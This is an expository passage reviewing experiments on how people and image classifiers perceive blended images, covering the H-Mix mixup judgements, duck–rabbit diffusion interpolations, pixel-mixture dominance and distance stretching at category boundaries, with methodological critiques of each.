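But the S-shape is not very secure. Collins's master's dissertation, *Improving Machine Learning Systems by Eliciting and Incorporating Additional Human Knowledge* (2022), reports the first batch of the same task, in which 33 people judged 810 blends. The medians lay close to the true coefficients, with no obvious bend. Collins attributed the good fit to averaging, because individual pictures and category pairs still deviated a lot. Those 810 blends make up 39 per cent of the final set, so the S-shape must come mostly from the later blends and participants.

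In the first batch, each pair of photographs appeared at three coefficients, so a participant who saw the same pair twice could compare the blends. In the second, each pair appeared only once. This difference might lead people to spread their answers differently even if categories played no part, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

H-Mix also lacks the evidence needed to identify categorical perception, because it has no discrimination task and all its blends mix two different categories. A useful control would be to blend two photographs of cats, show people both originals, and ask how much of each went into the blend. If the S-shape appeared for these blends too, categories would not be its cause.

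Confidence showed a clearer pattern, falling as blends approached an even mix. Average confidence was 0.79 for blends at 0.1 or 0.9, 0.72 at 0.25 or 0.75, and 0.63 at 0.5. Confidence varied between participants, with standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.20, but the standard error of an average over 81 people is about 0.02, far smaller than the drop from 0.79 to 0.63.

The confidence ratings concern the proportions, so low confidence at 0.5 means that people found an even blend hard to estimate, not that they couldn't recognise the objects. They were least confident at 0.5 even though their median report there matched the true proportions. This would make sense if people made errors in opposite directions that cancelled out.

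### What averaging pixels does to a picture

Why would people see almost nothing but bird in an even blend of a bird and a cat? One possible reason has to do with contrast. If a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of σ₁, then multiplying them by λ reduces the standard deviation to λσ₁. The other photograph keeps (1 − λ)σ₂. The two contribute equal contrast when

λ = σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

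Suppose the pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 in a photo of a dark bird against a bright sky, and 20 in a photo of a grey cat on a grey sofa. At λ = 0.5, the bird's contrast is 30 and the cat's is 10. They are equal only at λ = 0.25, when the cat photo has three quarters of the weight. Sharp outlines and each animal's position in the frame also affect visibility, so equal contrast is only a first approximation to equal visibility.

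Contrast could also produce an S-shape without any effect of categories. If two photographs each have a pixel standard deviation of 50, blending them at λ = 0.1 reduces one to 5 and the other to 45. A viewer who can't find the fainter photograph will put the slider at or near zero. At λ = 0.9 the other photograph is the faint one, and the slider goes at or near the opposite end, so the curve has to rise more steeply in between.

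Other researchers had noticed that blending two images with equal weights may not produce what looks like an equal mix. Collins mentions between-class learning, in which Tokozume and colleagues adjusted the mixing by hand to suit human perception, but she notes that they ran no studies to check whether people agreed.

Averaging two pixel values also does not average the light they produce. On a typical screen, the light a pixel emits rises roughly with the power 2.2 of its value. An equal blend of 100 and 200 has a value of 150, which gives about 31 per cent of the maximum light, while the average of the light from 100 and 200 is about 36 per cent. This objection is weaker than the one about contrast, because perceived brightness is not proportional to light either, and pixel values follow perceived brightness fairly well.

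A viewer may also not have one stable impression to report. Collins and colleagues point to binocular rivalry, in which a person shown a different picture in each eye sees the two alternate. The comparison is loose because a blend presents the same image to both eyes, but someone viewing a cat-ship blend might still see the cat at one moment and the ship at the next. A single slider position would then record the last impression or some average of the two. Two repeated trials per person can't rule this out.

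The low resolution of CIFAR-10 adds to the difficulty. According to Collins, the blends in the first batch kept the original 32 by 32 pixels, and an endpoint can be hard to recognise even before blending. Collins and colleagues checked how much this mattered by looking up the entropy of each endpoint's label in CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels per photograph. Participants were markedly less confident about blends of two ambiguous photographs (entropy of 0.5 or more) than about blends of two clear ones (0.1 or less). But the researchers found no significant effect of ambiguity on how far people's estimates were from the actual mixing proportions.

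This suggests that unclear endpoints don't explain the large departures, although the check is not strong. Only about 30 per cent of the photographs in CIFAR-10H drew much disagreement, so fewer than one blend in ten would have two such endpoints if the researchers drew them at random. Collins and colleagues leave open what does predict a large departure. The contrast of the two photographs would be an easy predictor to test, since it can be computed from the pixels.

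Despite these problems, pixel averaging has an advantage over other methods because a single number tells the experimenter exactly how each image was blended. Images from a generative model may look more natural, but they have no equally simple number to compare with people's answers. Networks also receive pixel averages during mixup training, so people's judgements of these images are the right ones for checking mixup's labels.

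### Naming a blend freely

In both tasks so far, participants knew the two categories. To find out whether people would see a bird and a cat without being told the categories, Collins and colleagues had eight people judge 100 blends from the same collection, at coefficients of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each person saw 25 blends, and two people saw each blend. Participants knew that every image combined other images but not which ones.

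The participants judging blends filled in a form from *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), which had used it for ordinary photographs. A participant names the most probable category and gives it a percentage. They can also name a second category with its own percentage, and they tick any categories that the image definitely doesn't belong to. As in the other tasks, participants predicted what other people would see.

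Collins and colleagues turned each response into a soft label over all ten categories. On average, 38.3 per cent of the probability fell on categories that were not in the blend, a figure they call remarkable. For one even blend of a horse and a ship, the averaged human label differed sharply from the half horse, half ship label that mixup assigns, though another published example matched its source categories well. They conclude that blends don't consistently look like the categories that went into them. They also note that people named absent categories in an experiment by Gruber and colleagues with 50/50 mixtures.

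The probability that people gave to the endpoints had a correlation of 0.52 with the mixing coefficient, even though people did not know what had been blended. A straight line on the coefficient therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation (0.52² ≈ 0.27), which leaves plenty of room for other influences.

The 38.3 per cent is harder to interpret, because participants didn't assign all of it themselves. If a participant's percentages add up to less than 100, a rule spreads the remainder equally over every category they neither named nor ruled out. In an example from Collins, Bhatt and Weller, a participant gives 70 per cent to truck and 20 to automobile, which leaves 10 per cent to distribute. If the percentages reach 100 but the participant hasn't ruled out all the other categories, the rule reserves a share of 0.1 for those that remain.

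Here is what the rule does with some hypothetical responses to a blend of a cat and a ship:

| Response | Categories ruled out | Probability on categories not in the blend |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 60, ship 40 | All eight others | 0% |
| Cat 60, ship 40 | None | About 10% |
| Cat 50, ship 20 | None | 30% |
| Cat 57, no second choice | None | 38% |
| Cat 60, frog 40 | All eight others | 40% |

Only the last person reports seeing something that isn't there. The fourth names only a correct category but still ends up with almost exactly the published average. In principle, the whole 38.3 per cent could arise even if no participant named an absent category. At the other extreme, if everyone's percentages added up to 100, the rule could account for at most about 10 points, and the other 28 would have to come from categories that people named.

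We can't tell from the published average where the true value lies between these extremes. Unassigned probability does reflect uncertainty, since a person who gives the cat only 57 per cent is evidently unsure, but being unsure that an image shows a cat is different from seeing a frog in it. The reserved share of 0.1 is also somewhat arbitrary as a measure of perception, because Collins chose it on held-out data when training classifiers on soft labels for ordinary photographs, as she explains in her dissertation.

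People using the same form also spread probability over additional categories for unblended photographs, for example from automobile to truck, so some of the 38.3 per cent would probably appear without blending. A fair baseline would use unblended photographs of similar quality, with the same eight people and the same rule.

The simplest check is to count, in the raw responses, how often the first category a person names is neither of the endpoints. This needs no new participants, and the result wouldn't depend on the rule for leftover probability. It would still come from only eight people, though. Because the sample is that small, the margin of ±0.6 points that Collins and colleagues attach to their average also shouldn't be read as the likely error for people in general.

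*inversedMixup* (2026), a paper on blending text, distinguishes two ways a blend can have the "wrong" label. In "inside" intrusion, the blend belongs to the category of one endpoint, as the bird judged at 0.99 seems to. In "outside" intrusion, it belongs to a category that neither endpoint has. Asking people to estimate proportions on a slider can reveal only inside intrusion, while free naming can reveal both kinds.

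*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) assumes that a model is more likely to give a blend a label that fits neither image when the two images are far apart. One could check whether people likewise give more unrelated names to blends of horses and ships than to blends of cats and dogs. But 100 blends spread over 45 category pairs is only about two per pair, far too few to tell.

### Using the blends to test a model

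All three tasks compare people with mixup's labels, not with a trained model's answers or representation. A network trained with mixup may not reproduce those labels, and one trained on ordinary photographs was never trained on them. So people who disagree with mixup about a blend of a bird and a cat may still agree with a particular classifier. Collins and colleagues trained classifiers on the human labels but scored the classifiers on ordinary photographs.

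They suggest that others could use H-Mix as a probe set, meaning images kept out of training and used only to examine a model. A researcher would feed the 2,070 blends to a classifier, take the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that it assigns to the two endpoints, and compare p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) with the proportion that people reported. For example, if the classifier assigns a blend of bird and cat 0.60 bird, 0.10 cat and 0.30 frog, the number to compare is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86.

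This calculation excludes the frog because participants in the second task couldn't report one. Excluding it is fair to the model but discards what may be the model's most interesting mistake. Using the free labels would keep the frog, but they cover only 100 blends, and using them raises the unsolved problem of leftover probability.

The researcher would also need to measure how well one human judge predicts another. When two judges disagree widely about a blend, their average is a poor target, and a model that misses it may still be at least as close to each judge as the judges are to each other. H-Mix allows this check across the whole collection, but barely for a single image.

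Whether a network's response to blended images looks linear can depend on whether its logits or its probabilities are plotted. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to do machine-learning research, proposes plotting the logits against the mixing coefficient and predicts a roughly straight line after mixup training. But the softmax turns a straight line in the logits into an S-shape in the probabilities, like that of the median human report, just as evenly changing distances gave S-shaped reports in the cat-and-ship calculation. Since people reported proportions between 0 and 1, the comparison with H-Mix should use probabilities.

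The results may also be specific to CIFAR-10, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend repeating the tasks with other image collections and with sound or video. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) has since compared people with eight image classifiers on 300 images that fall between a duck and a rabbit. Those images vary in how the two concepts are mixed, not in how pixels are averaged, so they don't look like double exposures. However, the study can't show whether people would repeat their H-Mix judgements on sharper photographs.

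## Do image classifiers switch category where people do?

To find the point at which people stop calling a blend a duck and start calling it a rabbit, a researcher needs a graded series of blends and a choice between the two names. People's estimates of the proportions in a blend don't show this point. To compare a classifier with people, the researcher also has to turn its probabilities into the same choice. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) did both in *A Framework for Generating Semantically Ambiguous Images*, first with duck-rabbit blends and then with elephant-rabbit blends. Their paper also appears under the title *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*.

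The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a program that generates images from text. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps, steered by an embedding of the prompt. The embedding is a table of numbers from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to give similar numbers to pictures and captions that belong together. Hu and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two prompts:

emb(λ) = λ · emb("a rabbit") + (1 − λ) · emb("a duck")

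This is the mixup formula applied to descriptions, with the rabbit as the first endpoint. Stable Diffusion then generates one new picture from the mixed description, such as a furry animal with a bill.

The researchers used rabbit shares of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which a pilot had shown to cover the change from duck to rabbit. They combined each share with six guidance scales from 2.5 to 15, which set how strongly the prompt influences the picture. They generated 300 pictures, using ten random starting patterns, or seeds, for each combination.

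### From two-way choices to a switching point

Twenty people took part in the duck–rabbit experiment on their own devices, including phones. Each person judged all 300 pictures in random order, seeing each picture for half a second before choosing "duck" or "rabbit". Hu and colleagues excluded one person with implausible response patterns, which left 19.

At each guidance scale, a person therefore gave ten answers for each rabbit share. Suppose someone answers "rabbit" for 1, 3, 6, 9 and 10 of the ten pictures as the share rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The switch happens somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5, and a logistic curve gives a more exact estimate:

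P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(λ − m)))

Here m is the point of subjective equality, where the two answers are equally likely, and k sets the steepness. The curve that best fits these answers has m = 0.46 and k = 15.4. Its slope at m is k/4, or about 3.9, so increasing λ by 0.01 near m adds about four percentage points to the share of "rabbit" answers.

Hu and colleagues report two numbers for each curve. "Bias" is m − 0.5, so a negative value means answers switch to "rabbit" before the rabbit prompt has half the weight. "Sensitivity" is the slope. Their printed formula uses one symbol for both k and the slope, but the published values only make sense as slopes. If people's value of 3.94 at the lowest guidance scale were k, they would have called 31 per cent of the pictures rabbits at λ = 0.3, but the paper reports curves that cover nearly the full range of responses.

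People sometimes press the wrong key, so the curve should not have to reach exactly 0 and 1. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024), which used the same curve-fitting software, psignifit, gives the usual form:

ψ(x) = a + (1 − a − b) · S(x)

S is the logistic curve, a is the level at which responses flatten out at the bottom, and b is how far below 1 they flatten out at the top. Hu and colleagues set a and b equal, which keeps the halfway point of the curve at m. The software also combines the answers with prior assumptions about plausible values. In the blood-cell study, the switching point was assumed to be equally likely anywhere in the sampled range, and gradually less likely up to half a range beyond it. With only ten answers per blend, such assumptions can noticeably affect an estimate, especially of the slope.

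### Making a classifier choose

The eight classifiers had all learned from ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 narrow categories. None of these is simply "duck" or "rabbit". Hu and colleagues assigned two categories to the duck (drake and red-breasted merganser) and three to the rabbit (wood rabbit, hare and Angora rabbit). For each picture, they averaged the softmax probabilities within each group to get d for the duck and r for the rabbit, and then calculated

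P(rabbit) = r / (r + d)

Suppose a classifier gives drake 0.20, merganser 0.10, wood rabbit 0.15, hare 0.12 and Angora 0.03. The duck classes average d = 0.15 and the rabbit classes average r = 0.10, so P(rabbit) = r/(d + r) = 0.40. The probability assigned to all other classes, which also happens to be 0.40, is not counted, like the frog in the bird–cat calculation.

An alternative is to add the probabilities in each group, as *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) did. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) averaged them and defended this as the principled way to go from narrow categories to broad ones. Adding would give 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50 in the example and multiply the odds of "rabbit" by 1.5 for every picture, because the rabbit has one more category than the duck. Averaging therefore can't explain why the classifiers lean towards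 rabbits, since adding would make them lean further. The effect would be small in any case, moving the switching point by about 0.015 for a curve with a slope of 7.

The researchers then turned each probability into an answer by random draw, so a P(rabbit) of 0.40 had a 40 per cent chance of giving the answer "rabbit". They used ten seeds to get ten answers at each rabbit share, as many as each person gave, and fitted the same curve.

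The draws make the two data sets alike in form but add noise to the classifier's results. In the first version of the paper, each classifier went through the pictures once, and the draws alone could have shifted its switching point by about 0.02. The revised version uses 20 simulated participants per classifier, which averages out much of this noise. But these participants differ only in their random draws, so adding more would narrow a classifier's confidence interval without showing how it treats other pictures.

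### Where they switched

At guidance scale 2.5, people had an average bias of −0.006, and ConvNeXt, one of the more recent classifiers, had one of −0.104 in the revised version. People therefore switched at 0.494 and ConvNeXt at 0.396, about one step of the series apart. With the rabbit prompt weighted at 0.45, people would usually answer "duck" and ConvNeXt "rabbit".

The table gives people's average bias and the lowest and highest bias among the eight classifiers. The duck–rabbit figures come from the first version, which gave ConvNeXt a value of −0.14 at guidance scale 2.5. The elephant–rabbit figures come from the revised version.

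| Guidance scale | Duck–rabbit: people | Duck–rabbit: classifiers | Elephant–rabbit: people | Elephant–rabbit: classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.00 | −0.14 to −0.08 | 0.026 | −0.009 to 0.031 |
| 5.0 | −0.02 | −0.12 to −0.07 | −0.006 | −0.035 to 0.012 |
| 7.5 | −0.02 | −0.10 to −0.05 | 0.001 | −0.039 to 0.023 |
| 10.0 | −0.03 | −0.10 to −0.04 | −0.006 | −0.035 to 0.027 |
| 12.5 | −0.01 | −0.10 to −0.02 | −0.019 | −0.061 to 0.029 |
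| 15.0 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.00 | 0.013 | −0.054 to 0.006 |

For ducks and rabbits, classifiers called a picture a rabbit earlier than people did in 47 of 48 comparisons. The exception was AlexNet, the oldest and simplest of the eight classifiers, at guidance scale 15. The average classifier bias shrank from −0.11 at the lowest guidance scale to −0.05 at the highest. The bias towards "rabbit" differed little between designs, even for ViT, a transformer, and CORnet-S, which is modelled on the brain's visual system.

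The classifiers lean towards rabbits only when they see mixtures. To check that they could recognise generated ducks, Hu and colleagues also tested them on 120 pictures made from the unmixed prompts. Seven classifiers got all of them right, and AlexNet got one wrong.

The cause of this difference is still unknown. Hu and colleagues ask whether it comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated pictures, which may themselves contain more rabbit features than duck features. They also cite earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely on texture far more than people do. If Stable Diffusion puts rabbit fur on a duck-shaped body when the rabbit's share is only 0.4, a classifier that relies on texture will label the picture "rabbit", while a person who relies on shape will call it a duck. Removing the texture, for example by reducing the pictures to outlines, would test this.

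A general preference for the rabbit categories isn't enough to explain the result. Another 20 people judged the elephant–rabbit pictures, for which the classifiers used the same three rabbit categories, and people and classifiers differed much less. AlexNet leaned towards elephants at every guidance scale. At guidance scale 2.5, where people and classifiers had differed most over ducks and rabbits, seven of the eight classifiers switched closer to the midpoint than people did. Some clear differences remained, such as at 12.5, where ViT had a bias of −0.061 (95 per cent interval −0.075 to −0.052), while people's interval ran from −0.034 to −0.007.

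The intervals describe how the average would vary with different participants or different random draws, but not with different pictures, because everyone judged the same ones. With ten seeds per combination, a few odd pictures could move every curve. People and classifiers were given the same pictures, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either switching point alone. The comparison still covers only two pairs of animals, both of which include a rabbit.

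### Are the classifiers' boundaries sharper?

Hu and colleagues also conclude that classifiers are more sensitive than people, meaning that they switch labels more abruptly. The evidence for this is weaker because something is wrong with the published table. In the revised version, 43 of the 54 duck–rabbit sensitivities and 39 of the 54 elephant–rabbit sensitivities lie above their own 95 per cent intervals. For example, people's sensitivity to the elephant–rabbit pictures at guidance scale 10 is listed as 7.04, but its interval runs from 5.001 to 6.527.

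Rounding can't produce gaps this large or put all the misplaced estimates on the same side. The intervals may belong to a different quantity. The estimates are averages of slopes fitted to individual participants. Averaging the participants' curves instead would produce a shallower curve, because their switching points differ, so an interval based on that curve would be lower. It is unclear from the paper whether this happened.

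Even without the intervals, the estimates don't consistently show classifiers to be more sensitive than people. In the revised elephant–rabbit results, people were more sensitive in 15 of 48 comparisons. In the first version, 21 of the 48 classifier values for ducks and rabbits are either 7.61 or 7.62, which looks like a ceiling in the fitting procedure. If a classifier answers "duck" for all ten pictures at one rabbit share and "rabbit" for all ten at the next, the data show only that the change is steep, and the software's prior assumptions determine the exact slope.

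Changing a classifier's softmax temperature also changes its slope, but hardly moves the point where the two animals are equally likely. So switching points are a better basis than slopes for comparing people and classifiers.

People's curves were shallowest at guidance scale 2.5 for both pairs of animals. This is plausible because Stable Diffusion follows the prompt only loosely at that setting, so the pictures may show neither animal clearly.

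### Whose midpoint is it?

The main objection to the study is that another model defines the scale. A rabbit share of 0.5 means halfway between two CLIP embeddings, but the picture may not be halfway between a duck and a rabbit in any other sense. People switch near this midpoint, which leads Hu and colleagues to suggest that human perception may be more aligned with the structure of CLIP. To assess that claim, we need to know how much the midpoint depends on the choice of method.

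Karris, Flores and colleagues (2025), who studied the same version of Stable Diffusion in *Which Way from B to A*, report that the blended images depend a good deal on how the prompt embeddings are interpolated. A CLIP embedding of a prompt has 77 rows of 768 numbers, and linear interpolation mixes each row with the row in the same position in the other embedding. But Stable Diffusion produces the same picture whatever order the rows are in, so they can be paired differently, for instance to minimise the total distance between paired rows.

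Suppose the duck's embedding has two rows of one number each, 0 and 10, and the rabbit's has 9 and 1. Averaging the rows in the given order puts the midpoint at 4.5 and 5.5. Pairing 0 with 1 and 10 with 9 instead puts it at 0.5 and 9.5. The halfway embeddings are very different even though the endpoints are the same.

Karris and colleagues compared these methods on 10,000 pairs of captions. They used a standard model of perceived image similarity to measure how much each picture in a series differed from the next. Pairing the nearest rows gave significantly smoother series for the more similar captions, but not for the least similar ones. In many cases where the nearest-row method did much better, the usual method had produced in-between pictures unlike either endpoint.

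There are other reasons to doubt that equal steps in λ are perceptually equal. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion*, found that evenly spaced text embeddings don't give evenly spaced pictures. The picture may barely change over a long stretch of the scale and then change abruptly. They report that linear interpolation works well for related prompts such as "a dog" and "a cat", but less well for unrelated ones. This is somewhat reassuring about ducks and rabbits, which are also related.

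*Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (2023) prefers spherical to linear interpolation because Stable Diffusion produces corrupted pictures when the length of the mixed embedding falls outside a certain range. The linear midpoint of two equal-length vectors at right angles has only 71 per cent of their length, whereas spherical interpolation follows an arc and preserves the length. *IMPUS* (2023), which describes a method for morphing one image into another, defends linear interpolation by citing evidence that CLIP's space is locally linear.

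Tests over many pairs of words can't establish that a particular midpoint is balanced. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) mixed the embeddings of 1,000 pairs of nouns and generated ten pictures from each mixture. With equal shares of the two nouns, the researchers detected one noun in at least two of the ten pictures for 95 per cent of pairs, and the other noun for 91 per cent. They had paired the nouns at random, so even if one noun dominated in every pair, it would be the first noun in about half of the pairs and the averages would still be nearly equal. They also used CLIP as the detector, so the detections aren't independent of the embeddings.

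Matsuhira and colleagues also found that only 62 per cent of the midpoints produced both concepts together in at least two of the ten pictures. The duck–rabbit curves pool the ten seeds at each rabbit share, so they could come from a mixture of ordinary ducks and ordinary rabbits, just as the bird–cat averages could come from a mixture of ordinary birds and ordinary cats. But the classifiers recognised the unmixed animals almost perfectly, so they would have agreed with people on nearly every picture if all the pictures had been clear. Some of the pictures must therefore have been unclear or unusual enough for people and classifiers to disagree.

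### What survives a change of scale

ConvNeXt switches from duck to rabbit earlier in the series of pictures than people do, and this doesn't depend on CLIP's scale. On any other scale that keeps the pictures in the same order, ConvNeXt would still switch first, and the pictures between the two switch points would still be ones that people mostly call ducks and ConvNeXt mostly classifies as rabbits.

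Rescaling λ can change which switching point is closer to the midpoint. On the scale λ^0.75, which keeps 0 and 1 fixed, ConvNeXt's switching point moves from 0.396 to 0.50 and people's moves from 0.494 to 0.59. ConvNeXt then looks unbiased and people seem to prefer ducks, although no answers have changed. Being closer to the midpoint therefore doesn't mean being more correct. People are closer to CLIP's midpoint only under the original interpolation, and the elephant–rabbit results at guidance scale 2.5 show the opposite.

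If researchers paired the rows of the embeddings as Karris and colleagues suggest, Stable Diffusion would draw different animals. This would create a new series rather than relabel the existing one, so researchers would have to measure again whether people and classifiers switch category at different points.

A scale based on people's own judgements could depend less on CLIP. Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion*, generated ten variants of each of 108 scenes, such as a fish in a coral reef. A similarity model put the variants in order, and then 1,113 people judged which of two variants was more like a third. The researchers used these judgements to estimate how far apart the variants look and to correct the order. In a separate memory experiment with 240 people, distance on this scale predicted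 which pictures people confused.

Pettini and colleagues kept the prompt the same within each series, so all the variants show the same kind of object. One could apply the same procedure to ducks and rabbits and express the switching points in units of perceived difference. "Halfway" would then be defined by human perception, but that would not make it the correct place to switch.

Researchers can also start from a network's boundary and test whether people find the stimuli there ambiguous. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) generated faces to which a network gives high probabilities for two emotions, such as fear and surprise. The entropy of people's judgements was mostly between 0.5 and 2.0, so people usually disagreed about the faces too, but to very different degrees. This design needs no midpoint, but it can miss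 faces that people disagree about and the network classifies with high confidence.

### Which photograph wins an even blend?

Pixel averages don't depend on an embedding. Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) used them in *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*. They made 90 pairs from 180 ImageNet photographs from different categories. From each pair they made an even pixel average and a second kind of mixture, described below.

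Six hundred people took part online, and each saw 30 mixtures of one kind. Each mixture appeared for 100 milliseconds, long enough to recognise an ordinary photograph but too short to look around it. Participants then typed what they had seen, or "none". Two examiners independently decided whether each answer referred to one photograph in the mixture, both or neither.

The researchers gave similar mixtures to VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. They counted a photograph as recognised if any of VGG19's five most probable categories for the mixture was also among its top five for that photograph alone. They repeated the analysis with the top two categories. For the even pixel averages, the results were:

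| | One photograph | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.5% | 6.0% | 23.2% |
| VGG19, top five | 76.5% | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| VGG19, top two | 74.5% | 4.1% | 21.4% |

Whichever rule Gruber and colleagues used, VGG19 usually recognised only one of the two blended photographs. A second network, ResNet, did so at a similar rate, 74.2 per cent with the top-five rule. How often VGG19 recognised both photographs or neither depends heavily on how many categories count, so the differences from people in those columns mean little. Adding random noise before the softmax also brought VGG19 closer to people, but Gruber and colleagues chose the amount of noise that gave the best match.

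VGG19 and ResNet have no feedback from later layers to earlier ones, so Gruber and colleagues infer that suppressing one photograph doesn't require a top-down process. Their result shows that a system can do this without such a process, but the human brain might still use one.

When people and VGG19 each picked exactly one of the two photographs, people's most common answer matched VGG19's 79.0 per cent of the time. Guessing between the two would give 50 per cent. Only 90 pairs were available, but even if just 65 met this condition, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 10 points either way, so the match would still be well above chance. The similar percentages alone don't show this agreement, because a network that always picked the photograph people missed could also pick one 76.5 per cent of the time.

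We can also use this agreement to compare switching points. If people see mostly the bird in an even blend of a bird and a cat, they should switch between the two at a blend that is less than half bird. If we assume that adding more of a photograph never makes it harder to recognise, people and VGG19 switched on the same side of 0.5 for about four pairs in five. The experiment used only one mixing coefficient, so it can't show how close their switching points were.

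### What makes a photograph win

Gruber and colleagues compared properties of the two photographs in each pair to explain which one won. For each property, they fitted a logistic model in which the odds of winning depend on the ratio of the two photographs' values, raised to a power β. A β of 0 means the property does not predict the winner.

| Property | β for people | β for VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
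| Gradient (strength of local changes in brightness or colour) | 1.38 | 1.72 |
| Low frequencies (strength of broad patterns) | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Global contrast | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Colourfulness | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Saturation | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Luminance | 0.07 | 0.04 |

If one photograph in a blend has twice the gradient of the other, the model predicts that people will choose it 72 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for VGG19. If it has twice the colourfulness, the predicted rates are only 52 per cent for people but 60 per cent for VGG19. Contrast, which may explain why a bird can hide a cat in an even blend, also predicted people's answers, but less well than the gradient did.

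The gradient alone predicted 74.0 per cent of people's choices and 77.2 per cent of VGG19's, which suggests that their agreement should be compared with a baseline higher than 50 per cent. If both tended to pick the photograph with the stronger gradient and their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree about 63 per cent of the time (0.740 × 0.772 + 0.260 × 0.228). Using all six properties, which predicted 78.6 and 81.0 per cent of choices, raises this to about 68 per cent. People and VGG19 actually agreed 79.0 per cent of the time, so they may share something that these properties don't capture.

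The estimate is rough because the agreement figure uses the most common human answer, which is probably easier to predict than individual answers. As with H-Mix, a fair comparison also requires knowing how often people agree with one another.

People and the networks differed more clearly on the second kind of mixture. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Gruber and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of the other. People recognised the phase photograph in 54.7 per cent of trials and never recognised the magnitude photograph. VGG19 recognised only the phase photograph in 36.3 per cent of cases and neither photograph in 59.6 per cent. Phase determines where edges fall, so VGG19 seems less able than people to recognise an object when its edges are in the right places but the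 magnitudes come from another photograph.

Gruber and colleagues compared VGG19's activity for a pixel average of two photographs with its activity for each original, layer by layer, to find where one photograph comes to dominate. In the first layers, the blend's activity correlated at about 0.7 with that of the dominant photograph and 0.6 with that of the other. Both correlations fell in the middle of the network and rose again towards the end. The gap between them widened sharply in the last three layers, which combine features from earlier layers into category scores.

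The researchers defined the winner by VGG19's output, so the layers nearest the output were bound to resemble the winner more. That resemblance therefore doesn't show that the network settles on a category late. The definition doesn't guarantee a gap in the first layers, though. A simple explanation for that gap is that the photograph with stronger edges supplies most of the edges in the blend, and early layers respond to edges before any category is involved.

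## Do distances inside a model stretch at category boundaries?

Gruber and colleagues compared VGG19's activity for each blend with its activity for the two originals. To find out whether a network separates categories more sharply than its input does, researchers usually compare each blend with the next one in a series. They pass evenly spaced blends through the network and measure the distance between neighbouring blends' representations at a given layer. These distances are all equal if the layer follows the series in even steps, but larger across the category boundary if the layer stretches there.

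Here is an example with invented distances for six blends of a cat and a ship:

| Neighbouring blends (share of ship) | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% and 40% | 1 | 3 |
| 40% and 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% and 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% and 100% | 1 | 1 |

In the late layer, the step from 20 to 40 per cent ship is three times as long as any other, while the early layer shows no stretching. If the network's answer also changes from "cat" to "ship" at about 30 per cent, the late layer stretches at the network's own boundary.

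Researchers can measure the distances in a network before the softmax to see how much those distances contribute to a steep identification curve. They can't determine this from the labels alone.

A peak can also appear for reasons unrelated to categories. Blends made by averaging pixels are equally far apart when λ increases in even steps, but a series from a generative model may change more in some places than in others. The distance measure can also create a peak. Many researchers use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations. It ignores the strength of the activity, which makes layers of different sizes easier to compare, but equal steps along a straight line don't produce equal angles. Suppose the endpoints' representations are equally long and at right angles, and the representation moves in a straight line from one to the other in four equal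 steps. The cosine distances are then 0.05, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.05, with a peak in the middle even though nothing has stretched. Researchers therefore need a baseline, such as the same network before training.

### Digits, cats and dogs

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal made these measurements in networks of increasing size. The smallest, with one hidden layer, learned to sort numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves centred on −0.5 and 0.5. After training, the hidden layer placed neighbouring inputs from an evenly spaced series furthest apart at the boundary between the two categories.

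They then turned to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it, and mixed the codes of two digits. The in-between images look like plausible handwriting, whereas averaging pixels would only superimpose the two digits. In a series from a 4 to a 9, the distances between neighbours were nearly equal before the classifier was trained, but afterwards they peaked clearly at its decision boundary.

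To see whether this held more widely, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal generated series for 4,500 pairs of digits. They kept the 1,650 in which the two endpoint categories together always received at least 95 per cent of the classifier's probability and the boundary was not too close to either end. They lined up the curves at the point where the classifier gave both endpoint categories equal probability, then averaged them. Distances stretched at this point in all three hidden layers, and most in the deepest.

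This selection is reasonable for testing whether distances inside classifiers stretch at category boundaries. But it removes every series in which the classifier strongly favours a third digit, and people sometimes report such "outside" intrusions in blends. Lining up the curves also discards where each boundary falls in its series.

For photographs, they trained a network on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs until it classified about 95 per cent of new ones correctly. The morphs formed a loop from a dog to a cat, then to a second cat, a second dog and back to the first dog, so they included blends within a category, a control that H-Mix lacks. The first layers had no clear peak between categories and mostly followed changes in the pixels, with the largest distance where a tongue appeared. The last convolutional layers had a clear peak between categories but still distinguished blends within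 a category. In the last hidden layer, only neighbouring morphs between a cat and a dog were far apart.

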